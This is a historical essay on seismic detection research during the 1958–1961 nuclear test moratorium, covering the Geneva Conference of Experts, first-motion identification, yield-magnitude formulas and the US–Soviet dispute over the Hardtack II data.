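# Seismic Detection Research During the 1958–1961 Nuclear Test Moratorium

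## The nuclear test moratorium and the detection system proposed in 1958

From the autumn of 1958 until 1 September 1961 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out no nuclear tests. Each government declared this informal moratorium for itself, and it never became a treaty. Meanwhile, diplomats from all three countries met in Geneva to negotiate a permanent ban on tests in the atmosphere, the oceans, space and underground. Most of the argument concerned underground tests. An explosion deep in rock releases no flash, sound or radioactive dust that a distant observer could detect. A seismograph can record the ground shaking thousands of kilometres away, but it also records earthquakes. In 1958 experts estimated that about 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The negotiators needed to know whether instruments could tell explosions from earthquakes,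 but they had little evidence.

In 1959 the American government began to fund research on detecting underground tests on a scale new to seismology, and the money turned a small field into a modern quantitative science. The talks still failed to produce a comprehensive ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, count more than 1,500 underground explosions by six countries in the next three decades, about one a week. Why did three years without tests and a new science of detection not lead to a comprehensive ban, and how much of the science came in time to matter? These questions are also relevant to anyone who hopes that a halt in AI development would give researchers time to work out how to verify it.

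### Fallout, and the quarrel over controls

Demands for a test ban grew out of fear of fallout, the radioactive debris that an explosion in the atmosphere scatters downwind. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, BRAVO, had a yield of 15 megatons. Yield is the energy of an explosion, measured in kilotons (kt) or megatons (1,000 kt) of TNT equivalent. Fallout from BRAVO contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Later that year debris from a Soviet test came down over Japan. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted extra cancer deaths if testing continued. Edward Teller, the physicist who did most to promote new weapons, answered that cigarettes shortened lives far more than fallout did.

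By the mid-1950s both superpowers were willing to discuss a ban, but they disagreed about what should come first. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes the American position since 1946 as requiring a working control system before any political agreement. Moscow wanted the ban first. Soviet officials feared that inspectors who arrived before a treaty bound the West would be spies. Western officials feared that the Soviet Union, a closed society, could keep testing in secret under an unmonitored ban and gain a lead in weapons.

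The Soviet and Western positions moved closer in 1957, at disarmament talks in London. The Soviet delegation surprised the others by accepting control posts on Soviet soil before a treaty was signed, and offered a moratorium of two or three years. It also took up a British suggestion that technical working groups study how to monitor a ban. In August, in *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension*, Eisenhower (1957) offered a suspension of up to two years, subject to conditions and safeguards. The two sides still had to settle how good the controls needed to be, which looked like a question for scientists.

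The two governments understood the purpose of the expert talks differently. In April 1958 Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Soviet officials read this as a promise that a treaty would follow once the experts had met. The Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was possible. This misunderstanding remained when Khrushchev accepted the talks on 9 May.

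### The dates of the moratorium

The Conference of Experts, a technical meeting held in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, agreed on a design for a monitoring system. The next day, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. He said his negotiators would be ready on 31 October. After the first year, the suspension could be extended one year at a time if the agreed inspection system was installed and working and the powers were making progress on wider arms control.

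Moscow had already announced a suspension on 31 March 1958, conditional on the West following suit. Eisenhower called it a gimmick, since the Soviet Union had just finished an intensive series of tests and the United States was weeks from starting its own. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 20 September, and all three powers rushed to complete as many tests as they could before the talks opened.

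The Americans fired their last shot on 30 October. The Soviet Union continued until 3 November, according to the foreword to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), a history published by the US Department of Energy. On 7 November, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) said that the Soviet shots had released the United States from its offer but that the country would continue the suspension "for the time being." It is hard to call these shots a violation, because Khrushchev had agreed to the date for talks but not to the American moratorium. None of the three powers tested for the next 34 months.

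The moratorium became less binding over time. In August 1959 Eisenhower extended the one-year pledge to the end of December. He then let it lapse, saying that the United States was free to test but would give notice first. On 3 January 1960, according to a chronology by the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Khrushchev promised not to test unless the Western nations did. The moratorium depended on little more than those two statements for its last twenty months. France, which had not joined it, tested its first nuclear bomb in Algeria on 13 February 1960.

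On 31 August 1961 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing, and the first explosion came the next day. The Soviet Union fired 45 shots in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton, including the largest bomb ever fired. In *The Need for Detection*, Bacher (1962), a physicist who had been on the American delegation in 1958, put the total at around 50 tests and 120 megatons. John Foster, the weapons scientist who wrote the foreword to Ogle's history, saw every sign of careful and deliberate preparation. The evidence for this is indirect, but the pace suggests it, because a country could hardly assemble the bombs, instruments and crews for an explosion every day and a half in the few weeks before an announcement. President Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had prepared to test while its diplomats were negotiating.

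An American intelligence estimate of December 1957 predicted that if Soviet leaders badly needed to test and ran a fair risk of being caught, they would probably denounce the moratorium openly and blame the West. Herbert Scoville of the CIA came to the same opinion after watching the Soviet delegation in Geneva. The Soviet government did roughly this in September 1961, and it tested in the atmosphere, where detection was easiest. Seismographs played no part in discovering that the moratorium was over. Bacher saw equipment in a college laboratory, no bigger than a portable television set, that had recorded the pressure wave of the explosion of 30 October 1961 on three successive trips around the Earth.

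The United States returned to testing more slowly than the Soviet Union. In August 1958 Eisenhower had told the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons laboratories, to keep their ability to test, and the laboratories planned new shots throughout the moratorium. According to Ogle, they lacked money and people for atmospheric tests. By April 1959 the Commission, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House had separately come to think that any future tests would take place underground or in space, and atmospheric testing received "little attention and less funding". From August 1959 the Pacific proving ground at Eniwetok was on minimum maintenance, though a return to full-scale testing was thought possible within a year. Nevada was better prepared because the Commission had approved tunnels and other work there after the Soviet shots of November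 1958. The first American test took place underground in Nevada on 15 September 1961, and the big atmospheric series in the Pacific did not begin until the following spring. Foster concluded that the Soviet Union could prepare in secret while the United States restricted itself. He was writing for people whose job was to keep the country ready to test, but the sequence of events supports his conclusion.

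### What a seismograph has to do

Monitoring an underground test ban takes four steps: detection, location, identification and yield estimation.

Detection means noticing that a seismic event has occurred. Earthquakes and explosions send out several kinds of wave. The fastest is the P-wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the Earth's deep interior much as sound travels through air. Surface waves travel more slowly, along its outer layers. Richards and Zavales write that, with few exceptions, the experts of 1958 to 1963 considered only P-waves when they tried to tell explosions from earthquakes. Surface waves later proved very useful for that purpose.

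A distant P-wave has to stand out against background noise, the constant small trembling caused by wind, sea and human activity. The US Air Force already ran a secret seismic network around the Soviet Union, with eight stations of its own and one British one, and on a quiet day it could detect ground motion of one or two millionths of a millimetre. The network's method is described in an appendix to a government report that was sent to the National Security Council with *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958). Each station had four seismometers, spaced evenly along a two-mile line where the site allowed. A P-wave from far away comes up almost vertically and reaches all four together, so their readings add up, while noise from local sources travels sideways and reaches each at a different moment, so it partly cancels. In theory, the ratio of signal to noise improves with the square root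 of the number of instruments, by a factor of two for four seismometers and about three for ten. Real arrays improve it by less. In 1959 an American panel estimated, in the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, that going from ten seismometers to a hundred would improve the ratio by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, compared with 3.2 under the square-root rule.

P-waves do not fade evenly with distance from their source. They are fairly strong out to about 1,000 km. Between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 km, in a belt seismologists call the shadow zone, they are weak or missing because a deep layer of rock that slows them also spreads them out. Beyond 2,000 km they become strong again.

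If enough stations record when the P-wave reached them, a seismologist can calculate where and when it started. The Air Force network could locate a source to within two to five miles. But about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as those of a 1.7 kt explosion, so each station's record is full of arrivals, and the analyst must first work out which signals at different stations, such as those in Alaska and Spain, came from the same event.

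Identification means deciding whether a detected event was an earthquake or an explosion. A detected event that cannot be classified from the instrument records is called unidentified. Diplomats came to negotiate in terms of the number of unidentified events because each one was a candidate for an on-site inspection.

Yield estimation works through seismic magnitude, a logarithmic measure of the size of an event. One step of magnitude stands for a tenfold difference in the amplitude of the waves. For the Nevada Test Site seismologists eventually settled on a relation of the form

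m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. On this formula a 1 kt explosion has a magnitude of about 3.9 and a 5 kt explosion one of about 4.5. The difference in wave amplitude is a little less than fourfold, and it is why so much of the bargaining in 1958 turned on whether a system should aim at one kiloton or at five. Earthquakes also become far more numerous as magnitude falls, so a lower target means weaker signals and many more of them.

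The constants depend on the rock. For the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, the relation published in 1992 is m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y. An event of magnitude 4.5 therefore corresponds to about 5 kt in Nevada and just over 1 kt in Kazakhstan. Nobody had these formulas in 1958, and the Air Force thought it could estimate the yield of a Soviet explosion from seismic signals only to within an order of magnitude.

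### First motion

In 1958 the only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was the direction of first motion. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward on every side, so the ground first moves upward wherever the P-wave reaches the surface. An earthquake is a slip between two masses of rock along a fault. Each mass compresses the rock in front of it and stretches the rock behind it, so the first pulse is a push in two opposite quadrants and a pull in the other two. Stations in the stretched quadrants record the ground moving down first.

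If even one station records a clear downward first motion, the event was an earthquake. If every station records an upward one, the event may have been an explosion, or an earthquake with no station in the quadrants where the first motion is downward. First motion can therefore identify some earthquakes but cannot prove that an event was an explosion. The method also needs stations all round the event. The experts settled on a minimum of five clear readings. A number like five is sensible because, if each station were equally likely to lie in a quadrant of upward or downward first motion, all five would record upward motion from only one earthquake in 32, about 3 per cent. With three stations, the figure would be one in eight.

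Real earthquakes do not behave like coin tosses. Stations cluster on land and leave the oceans empty. The waves that reach very distant stations leave the source steeply downward, and an earthquake in which one block of rock rides up over another pushes in that direction. Such an earthquake can look like an explosion at every distant station.

Noise does more harm because it can hide the first swing of a P-wave, which is often smaller than the swings that follow. An analyst then mistakes the next swing, which goes the opposite way, for the first. This can make an explosion look like an earthquake, the worst error a monitoring system can make. The experts therefore required the first motion to be at least twice as large as the noise. An event strong enough for five stations to detect may still be too weak for five stations to read the direction of its first motion, so a network can detect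 nearly all events but identify far fewer.

The Western experts pointed out that at most stations a technician could reverse the recorded direction of the first motion by switching a few wires, so readings from stations run by the suspected country proved nothing. Altering the explosion itself seemed harder, and the seismologists whom the American government consulted thought it unlikely that a tester could build a chamber that made the first motion go downward in some directions.

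### Rainier and the Bethe panel

Testers wanted to go underground partly to avoid weather delays. In 1956 the managers of the Nevada tests sometimes waited up to three weeks for a wind that would carry fallout away from people. On 19 September 1957 they fired a 1.7 kt device named Rainier at the Nevada Test Site, the first underground nuclear explosion to keep all its radioactive products in the rock. It showed that a country could test without fallout, and therefore without leaving debris in the air for others to collect.

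The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that seismographs could detect the Rainier explosion up to 250 miles (about 400 km) away. After seismologists protested, the Commission raised the figure to 3,700 km, based on a record from Alaska. The new figure was doubtful too. Richards and Zavales note that the Alaskan record contains many other wiggles of similar size within the same 24 hours, and that only someone who already knew when Rainier had gone off could have picked out the right one.

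Early in 1958 the White House asked a working group of the National Security Council to determine whether a test ban could be monitored. The physicist Hans Bethe, who opposed unlimited testing, chaired the group, whose members came from the weapons laboratories, the armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA. The Bethe panel reported on 27 March. It wanted about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, inspection teams with immediate access to suspicious sites, and the right to fly over parts of both countries on certain occasions. The network would take about two years to build. Richards and Zavales give the panel's figure as 24 stations in the Soviet Union, but the declassified text gives about 70 for the two countries together.

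The panel concluded that the stations would detect almost all underground explosions of 1 kt but could not identify them as nuclear. The Soviet Union and China had some 2,500 earth tremors a year of that size or larger, and seismologists could recognise about 88 per cent of them as earthquakes. That left about 300 a year to inspect on site. At 5 kt the number fell to 35. Even an inspection might be inconclusive, since proof required drilling down to radioactive rock and the team would have trouble finding the right spot to drill. The panel also warned that Rainier might be a poor guide, because the same explosion in a more compressible rock could produce a much weaker signal. It recommended that future American tests include special shots to measure this effect, and that any international control authority carry out its own nuclear explosions to improve its methods.

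Scoville, the CIA's representative on the panel, added a separate opinion that fewer stations would be enough if they were backed by inspectors. He thought a network could deter cheating without guaranteeing detection, as long as it made the risk of being caught too high, and that this risk rises quickly when a weapon programme requires several tests. He and the panel were applying different standards of adequacy, a difference that seismological measurements could not resolve. Richards and Zavales observe that the panel included no diplomats or political scientists, and that experts who begin by estimating a capability tend to end up judging whether it is acceptable.

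The panel did not agree on whether a ban would leave the United States better or worse off militarily. It predicted that if staff at the weapons laboratories believed a suspension was permanent, their groups would quickly break up, but that if they believed it was temporary, they could keep working and build up a stock of untested designs for when tests resumed. That prediction looks sound given that testing resumed in 1961. The panel's secret report includes an appendix by Bethe and the Livermore physicist Harold Brown on concealing underground tests, although Teller and other opponents of a ban charged that Bethe's group had completely ignored deliberate evasion. Bethe and Brown considered firing the bomb in a large underground cave, but judged that for a 50 kt test the digging would be very costly and perhaps impossible. The theory that such a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor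 of as much as 300 did not reach the negotiations until 1959.

### The Geneva system

At the Conference of Experts, scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met scientists from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. James Fisk led the Americans, including Bacher, who moderately favoured a ban, and Ernest Lawrence, who opposed one. The State Department sent three junior observers, while the Soviet delegation under the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov included a senior diplomat. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had said he saw no need to give the scientists political guidance.

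The Soviet side began by asking for a promise that tests would stop if the conference succeeded, but dropped the demand after two days. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for readers inside the US government, the discussions that followed were mostly technical. The Soviet scientists argued from theory and made detection look easy, while the Western scientists argued from measurements that made it look hard. The Soviet team claimed that sound waves in the air could be detected at long range. Three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the ranges were much shorter, and the Soviet delegation accepted the Western text with small changes.

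The delegates agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and at sea, where pressure waves, radio signals and radioactive debris all helped. Only seismic waves were available for detecting underground explosions, so these explosions determined the size of the network. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts, manned stations with seismic and other instruments, spaced to detect sound from atmospheric tests. Existing earthquake observatories would handle the rest. The Western delegates replied that existing stations could identify about 5 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kt or more, 50 per cent of those from 5 kt and 90 per cent of those from 20 kt, and that a possible violator could tamper with observatories under its control.

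Brown and Richard Latter, of the RAND Corporation, then worked out the American estimate of about 650 stations. They required first motion at five stations for 90 per cent of events from 1 kt upward. A rough calculation gives a similar number. The experts believed that identifying a 1 kt explosion required unusually quiet stations within 1,000 km. For an average point on the globe to have five stations that close, there must be one station for about every 630,000 square kilometres, or some 800 across the Earth's surface of 510 million square kilometres. Fedorov made clear that the Soviet Union would not accept a network as large as Latter and Brown's.

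The delegations compromised by raising the yield the system had to identify from 1 kt to 5 kt. The stronger signals would let the five stations stand farther from an event, so a much smaller network would be enough. Scoville credits the Western delegation with this step, and Richards and Zavales credit Sir William Penney, the head of the British scientists, with the design. This design, the Geneva system, called for 160 to 170 control posts on land (100 to 110 on continents, 20 on large islands and 40 on small ones) and about ten ships. The posts would be about 1,000 km apart in earthquake regions, 1,700 km apart in quiet continental areas and 2,000 to 3,500 km apart in quiet oceans. Each would have around ten seismometers and some 30 specialists, so the network would need about 5,000 specialists, not counting support staff. The Soviet delegation argued for 130 posts but accepted the larger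 figure just before the conference closed.

The proposed system would have put 15 to 20 posts inside the Soviet Union, each with foreign observers of a kind the country had never admitted. Scoville counted this among the major Soviet concessions, along with the agreement that aircraft could collect air samples over national territory with observers from other countries on board, and the principle that inspectors could visit the site of an unidentified event. The Soviet scientists had also pressed throughout for a system sensitive to 1 kt. Scoville took this as evidence that their government did not plan to cheat, since a government that did would have been happy with a less sensitive system.

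### What the system promised

The experts agreed that the Geneva system would identify 90 per cent of seismic events equivalent to 5 kt or more, and a small percentage of those around 1 kt. This meant that seismologists could recognise nine out of ten earthquakes of that size as earthquakes, not that they could identify nine out of ten explosions. An explosion would produce upward first motions everywhere, so it would fall into the remaining tenth, along with the earthquakes that seismologists could not identify. Soviet scientists estimated that about 20 events a year would remain unidentified, while the Americans estimated up to 100.

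Inspection was therefore part of the detection system, and the only part that could prove an underground test had taken place. Without it, Scoville wrote, a government could always claim that a deep explosion had been an earthquake, even at high yields. Inspectors would use the seismic data to narrow their search to a circle about five miles in radius, roughly 200 square kilometres, and look there for fresh tunnels or mine shafts, excavated rock, supply roads and cables. Such traces would stand out in an empty region but might be missed in a populated one. If the inspectors became suspicious enough, they would drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. For events below 5 kt, Scoville suggested visiting a random selection, so that no government testing at that level could be sure of avoiding inspection. The conference did not settle who would decide on a visit or whether Moscow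 could veto one.

Eisenhower welcomed the result as proof that supervising a ban was technically possible. The experts had been more guarded, calling a control system feasible "with the capabilities and limitations indicated", and the limitations were large. All their agreed figures for underground explosions came from one shot, Rainier, which had a yield of 1.7 kt and was fired in a single kind of rock. From it they had to estimate the signals of explosions from 1 kt to 20 kt anywhere in the world. The Rainier measurements were also poor. Bacher recalled sizable differences between the records of stations at nearly equal distances from the explosion. Seismologists put its magnitude at 4.25, give or take 0.4, and on the later Nevada formula an error of 0.4 changes the yield by a factor of three in either direction. As far as the Western delegates knew, the Soviet Union had never fired a nuclear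 device underground. Soviet scientists proposed to make up for the missing data with theory and measurements from TNT explosions.

The United States set off the next underground explosions in October 1958, in its last test series before the moratorium. The diplomats argued for three weeks about their agenda before starting on the draft treaty, and by then seismologists in Washington were using the new records to revise the experts' figures for the worse. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that Fisk, who had signed the Geneva conclusions, then told officials that the October data were considerably more reliable than those from Rainier.

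## How new explosion data multiplied the suspicious earthquakes

The American test series of October 1958, Hardtack II, consisted of 37 weapons and safety tests in Nevada. A few were underground and gave seismologists their first records of nuclear explosions in rock since Rainier. Historians disagree on how many were useful. Barth counts seven underground shots, five of which produced significant seismic waves. Richards and Zavales count eight and say that only two, Logan and Blanca, produced enough data to assess the Geneva system. The two counts of useful shots probably reflect different purposes. A shot well under a kiloton can add a point to a graph of magnitude against yield, but it shows little about how well a worldwide network would record a 5 kt explosion.

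Logan had a yield of 5 kt. Blanca, fired on 30 October, had a yield of 22 kt according to Barth and 19 kt according to Richards and Zavales. The current official figure is 22 kt. The difference matters little here because it changes Blanca's expected magnitude by less than 0.07.

### What the October shots changed

Seismologists working for the Air Force office that ran the secret detection network analysed the records, and senior officials discussed the results on 30 December 1958. A summary by the President's Science Advisory Committee, attached to the State Department record of that meeting, reported that the signal was only about 60 per cent as large as the experts had expected from the Rainier data. It also reported that, at stations more than 2,000 km away, the first motion was a smaller part of the signal than they had assumed.

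American seismologists cut their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06 because the readings from the seven best stations near the explosion now looked unusually large. This agrees with the other finding, since a signal 60 per cent as strong is about 0.2 lower on a logarithmic scale. But both estimates had a margin of error of 0.4 in either direction, about twice the size of the correction.

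They also became stricter about first motion. In the October records they had trouble telling which way the ground had moved first, so they now wanted the first motion to be three times as large as the background noise, instead of twice.

The experts had estimated that the Geneva system could identify 90 per cent of events at 5 kt. The Air Force's working group admitted that its data were inadequate, but concluded that the experts' statements about 5 kt "apply more nearly to about 20 KT". By a rough calculation, two of the changes raise the figure to about 12.5 kt. If the signal grows in proportion to the yield, as the American seismologists believed, an explosion must be about 1.7 times larger to produce the signal the experts had expected from 5 kt, and 1.5 times larger again to meet the stricter noise requirement. The weaker first motion at long range, for which the committee gave no figure,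 probably accounts for most of the remaining increase.

Officials disagreed about whether the failure was in detection or identification. Harold Vance, the acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had written a week earlier that the system could probably detect far fewer underground explosions than the experts had thought. Fisk told the meeting that detection had changed little and that the real loss was in identification. Vance's letter also proposed a treaty on atmospheric tests alone, with underground tests left for later negotiation. The Commission had more doubts about a test ban than any other agency, and the October data gave it a technical argument.

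Participants in the same meeting considered dropping an older American condition, that a test ban could last only if the powers made progress on wider disarmament. The United States eventually dropped it, but *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) points out that by then the new seismic data had created another obstacle.

When the Geneva talks resumed on 5 January 1959, the American ambassador, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, that identification would be reliable only for explosions of about 20 kt or more. Keeping the 5 kt target would take far more control posts. The Soviet delegation refused to consider the data, arguing that the Americans had not used the seismographs specified by the Conference of Experts.

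### From magnitude to the number of earthquakes

A small correction to the magnitude assigned to an explosion had large consequences because small earthquakes are much more common than big ones. As a rule of thumb, each one-unit drop in magnitude brings about ten times as many earthquakes. To find how many earthquakes a year are at least as large as a 1 kt explosion, a seismologist estimates the explosion's magnitude and counts the earthquakes at or above it. Lowering that magnitude by 0.3 roughly doubles the count.

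The American formula came from Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, who published it in *Amplitudes of Seismic Body Waves from Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1959). Temporary stations along a line from Nevada to Maine had recorded the explosions, together with many permanent ones. From 200 to 1,100 km the first P-wave weakened with the cube of the distance, so at 1,000 km it was 125 times weaker than at 200 km. Then it disappeared, and a different P-wave, which had travelled at a higher speed, took over. Romney also found that at any distance beyond 100 km the size of the waves was proportional to the yield. Since magnitude is a logarithm of wave size, ten times the yield adds exactly one unit:

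M = 3.65 + log Y

Latter, Martinelli and Teller (1959) gave a physical reason for the proportionality in *A seismic scaling law for underground explosions*. They assumed that the zone of permanently deformed rock around an explosion differs from one explosion to the next only in size, and that the rock beyond it transmits only low-frequency waves. The volume of the deformed zone is proportional to the yield. Waves much longer than the zone is wide depend mainly on that volume, so the distant signal should also be proportional to the yield.

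Soviet seismologists used the same explosions, but they left out the smaller ones and recalculated some of the magnitudes. Their formula was

M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

The table compares the two formulas and another American one, m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, which Richards and Zavales think Romney was using in this period. The last column shows how many times more earthquakes match an explosion in magnitude under the first American formula than under the Soviet one, assuming earthquakes become ten times as common with each unit decrease in magnitude.

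| Yield | American, 3.65 + log Y | Soviet, 4.2 + (2/3) log Y | American, 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | Ratio of earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kt | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.90 | 3.5 |
| 1.7 kt (Rainier) | 3.88 | 4.35 | 4.05 | 3.0 |
| 5 kt | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.37 | 2.1 |
| 20 kt | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.77 | 1.3 |

The American and Soviet formulas give magnitudes for a 1 kt explosion that differ by 0.55, which changes the number of earthquakes above that size by a factor of about 3.5. The experts of 1958 had thought that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a 1 kt explosion. The Americans now counted 25,000 and the Soviet scientists 7,400, a ratio of 3.4, so nearly all of their disagreement came from the formulas. The formulas agree at about 45 kt, so the dispute concerned small explosions, which are the easiest to conceal.

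The same rule roughly explains how each side revised the old total of 10,000 earthquakes. If signals are proportional to yield, Rainier's original magnitude of 4.25 implies a magnitude of 4.02 for a 1 kt explosion. The American formula gives a magnitude 0.37 lower, which raises the total to about 23,000. The Soviet formula gives one 0.18 higher, which reduces it to about 6,600.

Neither formula was clearly right. The first American formula, which Romney published, fits the American measurements of the two best-known shots rather badly. It gives Rainier a magnitude of 3.9 and Blanca one of 5.0, while the measured averages were 4.06 and 4.8. A straight line through those averages, which is the other American formula in the table, has a slope of two-thirds, the same as the Soviet formula, and gives a magnitude of 3.9 at 1 kt. By February 1960 American negotiators were evidently relying on something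 close to this second formula, because they took magnitude 4.75 to mean 19 or 20 kt. Romney's formula would have given less than 13 kt. Switching to the second formula would also have reduced the 25,000 earthquakes to about 14,000.

That leaves a constant gap of 0.3 between this second American formula and the Soviet one, enough to double the number of earthquakes. The two sides' averages for Blanca differed by the same amount, 4.8 for the Americans and 5.1 for the Soviet scientists. The decision to include or exclude the smallest shots therefore determined the slope of the line, and the choice of station readings determined its height. The formula seismologists later adopted for Nevada gives a magnitude of 3.92 at 1 kt, almost exactly halfway between the American 3.65 and the Soviet 4.2.

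### How many events would remain unidentified

The October data increased the number of unidentified events expected at a given yield, because more earthquakes were equivalent to that yield and stations could recognise a smaller share of them. For example, if 1,000 earthquakes a year match a certain explosion and the stations identify 90 per cent of them, 100 remain unidentified. If the number of earthquakes rises to 2,500 and the stations can identify only half, 1,250 remain unidentified, more than twelve times as many.

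This may explain a figure in Richards and Zavales, who write that Wadsworth told Tsarapkin that the number of earthquakes equivalent to a given yield might be ten to fifteen times higher than earlier estimates. The rise from 10,000 to 25,000 is only a factor of 2.5. A factor of ten to fifteen is more plausible for unidentified events.

In 1959, Romney told Congress to expect an even larger increase. He predicted that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year worldwide would be indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions, compared with the 20 to 100 the 1958 experts had expected. He placed 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. A year earlier, the Bethe panel had expected 35 in those two countries, though with a denser network of stations.

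Romney's range rested on separate estimates of how many earthquakes occur at each magnitude, how small an event the network could reliably detect and identify, and what magnitude corresponds to a given yield. He thought that 20,000 earthquakes a year had a magnitude of 4 or more, and that even the Geneva system would reliably detect events only down to a magnitude between 4 and 4.5. An error in any of these estimates carried through to the final number, and all three erred toward more unidentified events. Later measurements showed that the testimony had been far too pessimistic, but in 1959 nobody could check it against Soviet underground explosions because there had been none.

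American officials used inconsistent estimates. In September 1959 American and British scientists, including Romney, agreed on a table for Soviet territory, which appears in the State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*. They assumed that control posts would have the better equipment recommended by an American panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner, and that every explosion would shake the rock as strongly as Rainier had.

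| Equivalent yield | Earthquakes a year | Detected | Identified | Detected but unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 kt | 1,200 | 750 | 5 | 745 |
| 1–2 kt | 675 | 670 | 30 | 640 |
| 2–5 kt | 385 | 385 | 85 | 300 |
| Above 5 kt | 290 | 290 | 260 | 30 |

These figures support what Fisk had said the previous December. The network would detect practically every earthquake equivalent to 1 kt or more, but between 1 and 2 kt it would identify fewer than one in twenty. Above 5 kt it would identify nine in ten, as the Geneva experts had promised in 1958. The Americans and British therefore thought better equipment could largely restore the performance at 5 kt that the October data had cast doubt on. But these were predictions for instruments that no control post yet had.

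The October records also suggested a way to improve identification. In January 1959 the Berkner panel reported, according to the State Department, that long-period surface waves from explosions seemed to differ from those of earthquakes. Seismologists at the Lamont Geological Observatory in New York State had compared Love waves, which shake the ground from side to side, with Rayleigh waves, which roll it up and down. Using the ratio between them, a single station within 3,500 km could recognise about 10 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to 5 to 23 kt. The panel thought that the whole Geneva system could use surface waves to identify at least 25 per cent of events of 5 kt or more, perhaps many more. It based this on records from instruments not designed for the purpose, and warned that every estimate it used rested on a small sample, the Rainier and Hardtack II shots.

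### The seismic debate in Technical Working Group II

In November 1959, after ten months of refusals, the Soviet government sent its seismologists to discuss the new data. They met American and British scientists in Geneva as Technical Working Group II. Fedorov and Fisk again led the Soviet and American delegations, and Penney led the British. Romney presented the American analysis, and the Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko was its main critic. The group also argued about hiding explosions in cavities and about which events should qualify for inspection.

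The two sides also disagreed about the agenda. The American government had instructed its scientists to revise the 1958 estimates using the new data, but Fedorov wanted to keep the 1958 report as the agreed basis for a treaty. According to Barth, who read the verbatim records, Fedorov treated that report as a binding legal document containing established facts, and the American analysis of Hardtack II as mere "views".

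Soviet scientists first criticized the instruments. The Americans had recorded the October explosions with the Benioff seismograph, which they considered the best available for short-period waves. Ivan Pasechnik, the Soviet expert on instruments, argued that it distorted the signals considerably and that the two sides had agreed on a better design in 1958. If he was right, first motions would be easier to read at a properly equipped control post than the October records suggested.

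The American answers were not very consistent. Fisk said that no existing seismograph, Soviet ones included, met the 1958 specification, but other Americans said that the Benioff did. The Americans had also told the Soviet side that the Benioff outperformed the equipment specified in 1958 in a study of small chemical explosions, which is hard to reconcile with Fisk's statement that no such equipment existed. Fedorov remarked sarcastically that "the Bible was subject to many interpretations" but that the 1958 text was clear. Still, he had a weak case for ignoring the data completely, because readings from an imperfect instrument can be corrected or qualified, and the Soviet scientists themselves used these readings to calculate their own formula.

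The Soviet objections to particular data points had more substance. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded Logan and Blanca had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude, and their results varied widely. Riznichenko wanted to exclude two stations in southern California, Woody and Barrett, whose magnitudes for the same explosion were far below the others. He also wanted to exclude every station between 1,100 and 2,500 km from the explosion, roughly the shadow zone, where P-waves are weak.

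Seismologists calculate magnitude by correcting the size of the wave for distance. If the correction does not allow for the shadow zone, the magnitude calculated from a station there will be too low. Riznichenko argued that seismologists should not use readings from the zone until they had worked out this systematic error. Excluding low readings raised the average magnitude for Blanca and so reduced the number of earthquakes of the same size.

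Romney replied that there was no seismological reason to throw away valid measurements, and that the Americans used all of them. John Tukey, an American mathematician, criticized the statistics, saying that any statistician who worked as Riznichenko did "would be looked at in a very peculiar way" by the profession. Tukey had a good point about method, because a scientist who discards inconvenient readings can reach almost any average. But averaging everything does not remove an error that pushes all the readings from one zone in the same direction. The Americans had made a similar judgment about Rainier when they decided that its seven best nearby stations had read too high, so both delegations had doubted the readings that hurt their case.

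The quarrel over magnitude scales followed the same pattern. Charles Richter had defined magnitude for local earthquakes only. Seismologists later extended it to distant ones, and by 1959 they had three scales that did not quite agree and no reliable way to convert between them. A count of equivalent earthquakes is correct only if the explosion and the earthquakes are measured on the same scale. Riznichenko accused the Americans of using the local scale instead of the newer unified scale, and suggested that an "unobjective seismologist" who wanted low magnitudes would do the same. Romney called Riznichenko's presentation an "incredibly complicated distortion" of the scales. Both sides cited Richter and his colleague Beno Gutenberg as authorities.

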